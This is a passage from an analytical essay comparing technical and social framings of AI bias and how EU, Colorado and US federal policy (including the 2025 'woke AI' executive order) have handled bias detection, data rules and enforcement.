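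In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing early decisions. They asked 27 pairs of software students to rank proposed features for a bank's lending system, some fair and some discriminatory. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member firmly rejected an average of 5.23 discriminatory features, compared with 4.29 for the other pairs. But they gave top priority to fewer fair features, 1.69 compared with 2.21. The combined scores were close, at 6.92 and 6.50, and the researchers considered the sample too small for statistical tests. The results are therefore too weak to support the claim in the study's title.

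Diversity may more clearly affect which questions people ask. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) found that women and Black and Hispanic researchers were more likely than others to study the social effects of machine learning. If they leave the field, some of those effects may go unstudied.

None of this evidence justifies Hall and Pesenti's confidence. A company that hires a more varied team but doesn't change its data should not expect its products to become much fairer. The case for equal access to well-paid jobs in AI does not depend on whether varied teams make fairer products, and the Turing Institute's report makes that case on grounds of social and economic justice.

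### What engineers keep of intersectionality

If governments did make intersectionality central to AI policy, engineers would have to put it into practice. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, the 2023 review of 30 fairness papers, shows how much of it they tend to leave out. It checked the papers for six themes from the literature on intersectionality. It found that 97 per cent dealt in some way with complexity, which in computer science usually means many combined groups, but only 57 per cent dealt with social context and 53 per cent with power. These figures are generous, because a paper counted if it answered a single question about a theme, even implicitly.

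In one paper, researchers combined two data columns, ethnicity and marital status, into a variable called "EthnicMarital" and treated this as intersectional fairness. Another group tested its method on predictions of reoffending without asking whether anyone should make such predictions.

Subgroup figures are still worth having. Several of the papers took their idea of fairness from law, including the US "80 per cent rule", under which one group's hiring rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of four groups and hires 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 34 Black women. The hiring rate is 42 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, a ratio of 84 per cent, which passes the test. Comparing Black and white applicants gives the same result. But Black women's rate is only 68 per cent of each other group's,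 which shows up only when race and gender are checked together.

The employer could then meet the rule by hiring six more Black women, without learning why Black women had done worse or changing anything else about how it recruits. The review therefore accepts subgroup measures but calls on researchers to explain the history and power behind the groups they compare. That is a fair demand, although an engineer with a deadline will find it much easier to measure subgroups than to provide that explanation.

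### Duties that a regulator could enforce

Regulators face a similar difficulty, because they can check a company's hiring rate but not its contribution to "the balance of power". *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* cites the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued that anti-discrimination law treats racial discrimination as something a perpetrator does to a victim rather than as the conditions in which the victim lives. Structural inequality has many contributors and often no single perpetrator, so this kind of law has no one to hold responsible for it.

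However, if the law gives a duty to whoever is able to act, a regulator does not need to find a culprit. Some proposals in the documents and reports would work this way. A law could require companies to publish figures on recruitment, pay and harassment, tell people when a program has helped decide their case, and let them contest the result. Officials can check whether a company has done these things without first proving that it discriminated.

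Other proposals are easier to evade. A company can invite members of affected groups to a meeting and then ignore them, a practice described as "participation washing" in the Turing Institute's report. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the company to record what the participants asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. Compliance with recruitment and promotion quotas is easy to measure, but it does not show whether the new recruits have any influence.

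Three of the four reports in Ulnicane's study also suggest not building some systems, or abandoning them. AI Now's examples include tools that claim to detect a person's sexuality from a photograph or predict criminality from facial features. A regulator can enforce a ban on such tools at least as easily as a limit on their error rates. But a ban is hard to justify within the technical framing, which treats errors as the problem. A hostile government could do more harm with a program that identified gay people accurately than with one that guessed.

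## Who gains from each framing, and what governments have done since

Ulnicane and Aden suggest that the technical framing owes some of its popularity to people who benefit from it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Frames shape which problems and remedies people accept as legitimate, and therefore where money and effort go.
2. The technical framing offers quick remedies and leaves aside the political, social and economic causes of bias.
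3. This suits those who do well under present arrangements.
4. Those people therefore have a reason to promote the technical framing.

### From benefit to motive

The first step is plausible, but Ulnicane and Aden take it from earlier work on framing, including Rein and Schön's, and do not test it. An official who has only read about faulty data is unlikely to propose a right of appeal. But even if she also reads about unequal power and agrees, she may propose nothing because her minister wants AI companies to invest.

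The second step describes the framing fairly, but quick remedies also help the people whom bias harms. Black patients stood to gain most from repairing the US health-care algorithm, and waiting for a more equal society would not have helped them.

In the third step, Ulnicane and Aden do not say who benefits. They write of "existing hierarchies and structures", which cannot have motives, so the argument needs actual people or organisations. The most likely beneficiaries are companies that sell AI and public bodies that buy it. A supplier that answers a complaint with an update keeps its product on sale and avoids the question of whether anyone should use it. However, a company that tests its hiring tool and finds that it rejects too many Black women has produced evidence that those women could use in court. The social framing can also give the same company an excuse to do nothing.

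The fourth step is the weakest. Having a reason to promote an idea is different from promoting it, and many engineers may prefer technical remedies simply because they know how to make them. The suspicion comes from one of the documents in the study, AI Now's 2017 report, which warned that some people might have a "vested interest" in limiting discussion of bias to its more neutral, statistical sense. Ulnicane and Aden mention how some of the documents were drafted, but they did not look at lobbying, funding or what the drafters stood to gain. Their last two steps are therefore conjecture, which they acknowledge by writing "might".

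The social framing also has beneficiaries. Social scientists, campaigners and people who run consultations will get more work if governments accept that they are needed to address bias. The European Disability Forum, which represents organisations of disabled people, acknowledges in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that grants from the European AI & Society Fund make its work on AI possible.

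Ulnicane and Aden could answer that these interests are far from equal. A campaign group that loses an argument may lose a grant, but it does not own the software or decide who may inspect it. That is a good point about who has more influence, but it does not help decide which framing is right, because a self-interested person can still be correct about what causes bias and how to reduce it.

### Europe allows companies to look for bias

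Ulnicane and Aden left it to later researchers to find out whether the framings led to action. The EU's AI Act of 2024 reflects much of the technical framing. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, to look for, prevent and correct harmful biases in their data.

Developers often cannot detect or correct bias without sensitive information. An employer cannot check whether a screening tool rejects too many Roma applicants unless it knows which applicants are Roma. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. The EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to correct bias.

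The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Since 27 July 2026 it has also covered developers of other AI systems and the organisations that use AI, such as employers and public authorities. They must meet several conditions:

- The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and other data, including artificial or anonymous data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
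- The organisation must protect the data, limit who can see them and keep them from other parties.
- It must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- It must record why it needed them.

Article 4a should make it easier to find combined disadvantages that don't show up in averages, since nobody can calculate an error rate for Black women without data on race. The rule against sharing this data protects people's privacy, but makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a company's test.

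For most of the newly covered organisations, the article permits looking for bias but "does not create any obligation" to do so. Developers of high-risk systems will have that obligation, but the same regulation postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A company may therefore collect data on ethnicity to look for bias some sixteen months before the Act obliges any company to look. Legislators postponed the obligation because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and they wanted developers to be able to prepare.

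The European Commission's proposal, in the copy published by the Council of the EU, listed the permission among measures for "facilitating compliance with the data protection laws", which presents the problem as a burden on business. The final regulation calls the detection and correction of bias a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. The two descriptions support nearly the same rule, so a change of frame does not always change the policy.

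The EU's data protection authorities supported the extension in principle but wanted clear limits "to avoid potential abuse", according to the Romanian regulator's website, dataprotection.ro. In a joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked legislators to allow the use of sensitive data only where the risk of harm from bias was "sufficiently serious". They also objected to delaying the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's amendments, described in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, passed by 569 votes to 45 and required that the use of sensitive data be strictly necessary. The final text kept that requirement but not the authorities' wording about serious risk.

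EDF opposed the extension. It argues that companies will largely decide when they need sensitive data, and that people will have no chance to refuse. Developers of sign-language software, for example, could use recordings of deaf people's faces and movements without paying them or giving them a say in the product. EDF says that industry was the main force behind the change and that human rights bodies had not asked for it. Ulnicane and Aden need this kind of evidence for their argument, but EDF does not document the claim and was a party to the dispute.

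EDF is right that a rule against reusing the data does little if nobody checks whether it is followed. But a ban on using the data would make bias harder to detect. The researchers who exposed bias in the health-care algorithm could do so only because they knew which patients were Black.

EDF also points out that the AI Act treats discrimination as a product defect, like a fault in a light bulb. The authorities that enforce the Act have mostly technical expertise. Equality bodies could originally use the Act to request documents directly from companies. They must now go through these authorities, though they keep any powers they have under other laws.

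Other parts of the Act do not fit the technical framing. Before using a high-risk system, some organisations must assess how it will affect people's fundamental rights, though the EU has delayed this duty as well. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions has a right to an explanation. The 2026 regulation also bans AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without their consent, a use that better accuracy would not make acceptable. The regulation describes this use as violence against women in particular.

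The EU also had legal reasons to choose technical rules. It adopted the AI Act largely under its power to regulate the single market, which makes it easier to set standards for products than to reform schools or policing. Legislators who fully accepted the social framing would still have had to work within that power. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, trace the Act's design to the EU's existing product safety law.

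### Colorado drops a duty before it takes effect

Colorado's 2024 law came closer to the enforceable duties that a social framing might suggest. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in outcome as well as deliberate unequal treatment. The law applied to important decisions in areas such as work, housing, credit and health care. It also used familiar technical tools, such as regular assessments of a system's effects.

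Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Technology companies and business groups wanted a narrower law or more time, while consumer groups and trade unions resisted attempts to weaken it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump singled out Colorado's law in an executive order, saying it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, sued to stop the law.

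On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which never took effect, and relies mainly on notice and record-keeping. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, so an employer cannot escape liability by leaving a decision to a program.

The difference matters most before anyone has complained. The 2024 law would have let the state ask whether an employer had taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination, while the replacement lets it ask whether the employer told applicants about the program and kept the required records. Those records may help a rejected applicant in a discrimination case, but she has to suspect discrimination first and then find the time and money to pursue a case.

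Framing had some part in Colorado's decision to replace its law. Mark and Morison find that US policy commonly assumes existing laws and regulators can deal with harm from algorithms, and the replacement fits that assumption. But a lawsuit, pressure from Washington and the threat of losing business explain the decision at least as well. Party loyalty explains it poorly, since Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office both when Colorado passed the law and when it replaced it.

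### Who advises the states

A wider study of US states, including Colorado, offers some evidence about who shapes the frames. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) coded the risks in reports from the AI committees of 18 states and compared those risks with a research database that draws on 65 documents about the dangers of AI.

Half of the reports mentioned that AI may work less well for some groups, compared with 17 per cent of the documents in the database, and the reports often gave biased training data as the cause. Only 16 per cent of the reports mentioned the concentration of power or unfair distribution of benefits, compared with 41 per cent of the research documents, though the researchers did not identify this gap as statistically notable. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, when the committees turned to remedies for bias, they "reduced the problem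 to requiring model risk assessments". The committees seldom asked what to do if a system depends on policing or housing that is itself unequal.

New Jersey's committee said the state should give priority to underserved communities, but 19 of its 35 outside contributors came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. One of the three civic group contributors was affiliated with a government organisation.

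This supports Ulnicane and Aden's argument better than anything in their own documents, because it links a narrow view of bias to the people who advised the officials. But it does not prove that industry caused the narrow view. The researchers did not compare committees that heard from many companies with those that heard from few. Officials with little technical knowledge might have recommended risk assessments anyway, because these are easy to describe and resemble what regulators already do in other fields. The comparison with the database is also uneven, because its compilers chose documents that classify risks, while the committees also had to cover benefits, jobs and public services.

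### Washington and ideological bias

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which uses "bias" in a different way. The order argues that Americans will depend on AI to learn and to find information, so its answers must be reliable, and that they become less reliable when developers build "ideological biases or social agendas" into a model. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive of these ideologies, saying that DEI puts preferred outcomes ahead of the truth.

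The order gives three examples, without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in its pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first example resembles a well-known failure of Google's Gemini, and Google admitted in 2024 that some of Gemini's historical pictures were wrong. A developer can make a model less accurate while trying to make it more inclusive.

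Under the order, any large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that a federal agency buys must follow two principles. It must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be politically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not apply to private sales and allows exceptions for national security. A supplier can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions it gives its model. If a supplier breaks its contract and does not correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for the cost of removing the model.

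The order's definition of DEI covers much more than false pictures, including the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Ulnicane and Aden want intersectionality at the centre of AI policy, while the order lists it as a source of bias. Hall and Pesenti hoped that AI would help to reveal unconscious bias, which the order counts as ideology. The order therefore conflicts with part of the technical framing as well as the social one.

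The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, objected that the government was pressing companies to fit their models to its own ideology. The two principles can also conflict, because a truthful answer about why face-analysis programs failed darker-skinned women may need one of the concepts on the list. The order lets a model discuss these concepts when a user asks, but it gives no measure of neutrality, so a cautious supplier may avoid them altogether.

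The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance carries out the order through contracts, relying largely on documents from suppliers and a way for users to report problems. The effect on models depends on how willing agencies are to reject products and how much suppliers change their models in advance to avoid rejection.

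The order combines elements of Ulnicane and Aden's two framings. It shares the social framing's claim that AI is not neutral and that developers' values enter their products, but it treats the result as a loss of accuracy that the supplier can correct, as the technical framing does. It focuses mainly on users who receive distorted answers, whereas both earlier framings focus mostly on people who lose a job, a loan or their liberty because of a decision. However, some of its examples describe unequal treatment of a group, and a model that celebrates every race but one would also be biased under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition.

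Ulnicane and Aden mention an "illiberal backlash", in which some European governments objected to gender equality in AI policy, but they do not treat it as a rival account of bias. This is partly because the documents they studied end in 2018. Anyone who uses their scheme today needs at least a third category to cover this opposition.

### What changes when the frame changes

*From Words to Tools*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, compares four federal texts: executive orders from 2020, 2023 and 2025, and the Biden administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint and the 2023 order treated bias as a civil rights issue and favoured audits, impact assessments, documentation and redress. The 2025 order turned to purchasing rules and viewpoint neutrality, and contained little about harm to women at work.

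The contrast supports Ulnicane and Aden's first step, with two reservations. A frame includes a remedy by definition, so texts with different frames would naturally recommend different remedies. The president also changed between the 2023 and 2025 orders, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the frame from that of the election. Trump cancelled Biden's order six months before he issued his own on "woke AI", and he did not need a new definition of bias to do so.

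Biden's measures also had limited force. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was not binding, and Mark and Morison note that his administration relied mostly on voluntary standards, although it placed real duties on federal agencies in 2023. People gained no new right to challenge a company's algorithm, despite the administration's sympathetic framing of bias.

Mark and Morison's own comparison is harder to reconcile with the idea that framing decides policy. They used Bacchi's method to study government documents from 2020 to early 2025 on algorithmic decisions. US officials worried mainly about falling behind in innovation, the EU about a lack of public trust, and China about threats to political stability. Yet all three began to relax their rules or plans. The US revoked Biden's order. The EU withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI days after announcing a plan to raise €200 billion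 for investment. China softened its draft rules on generative AI after companies objected, and had begun to loosen its wider controls on technology in 2022.

Mark and Morison chose prominent documents rather than a representative sample, and they study AI decisions in general, not only bias. Even so, if three governments with different framings made similar retreats, something other than those differences must have mattered. Mark and Morison suggest competition, national security and renewed optimism about the technology. Ulnicane and Aden could reply that the race for AI leadership is itself a frame, which all three governments came to share. That may be true, but governments also have material reasons to believe in the race, including investment, jobs and military power.

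The kinds of rules each government kept match its original framing. Europe still relies on assessments and rights to an explanation, the US on existing law and government purchasing, and China on a requirement that AI content reflect "core socialist values". Framing seems to explain the type of rule better than its strictness, which depends more on what governments think is feasible and who is pressuring them.
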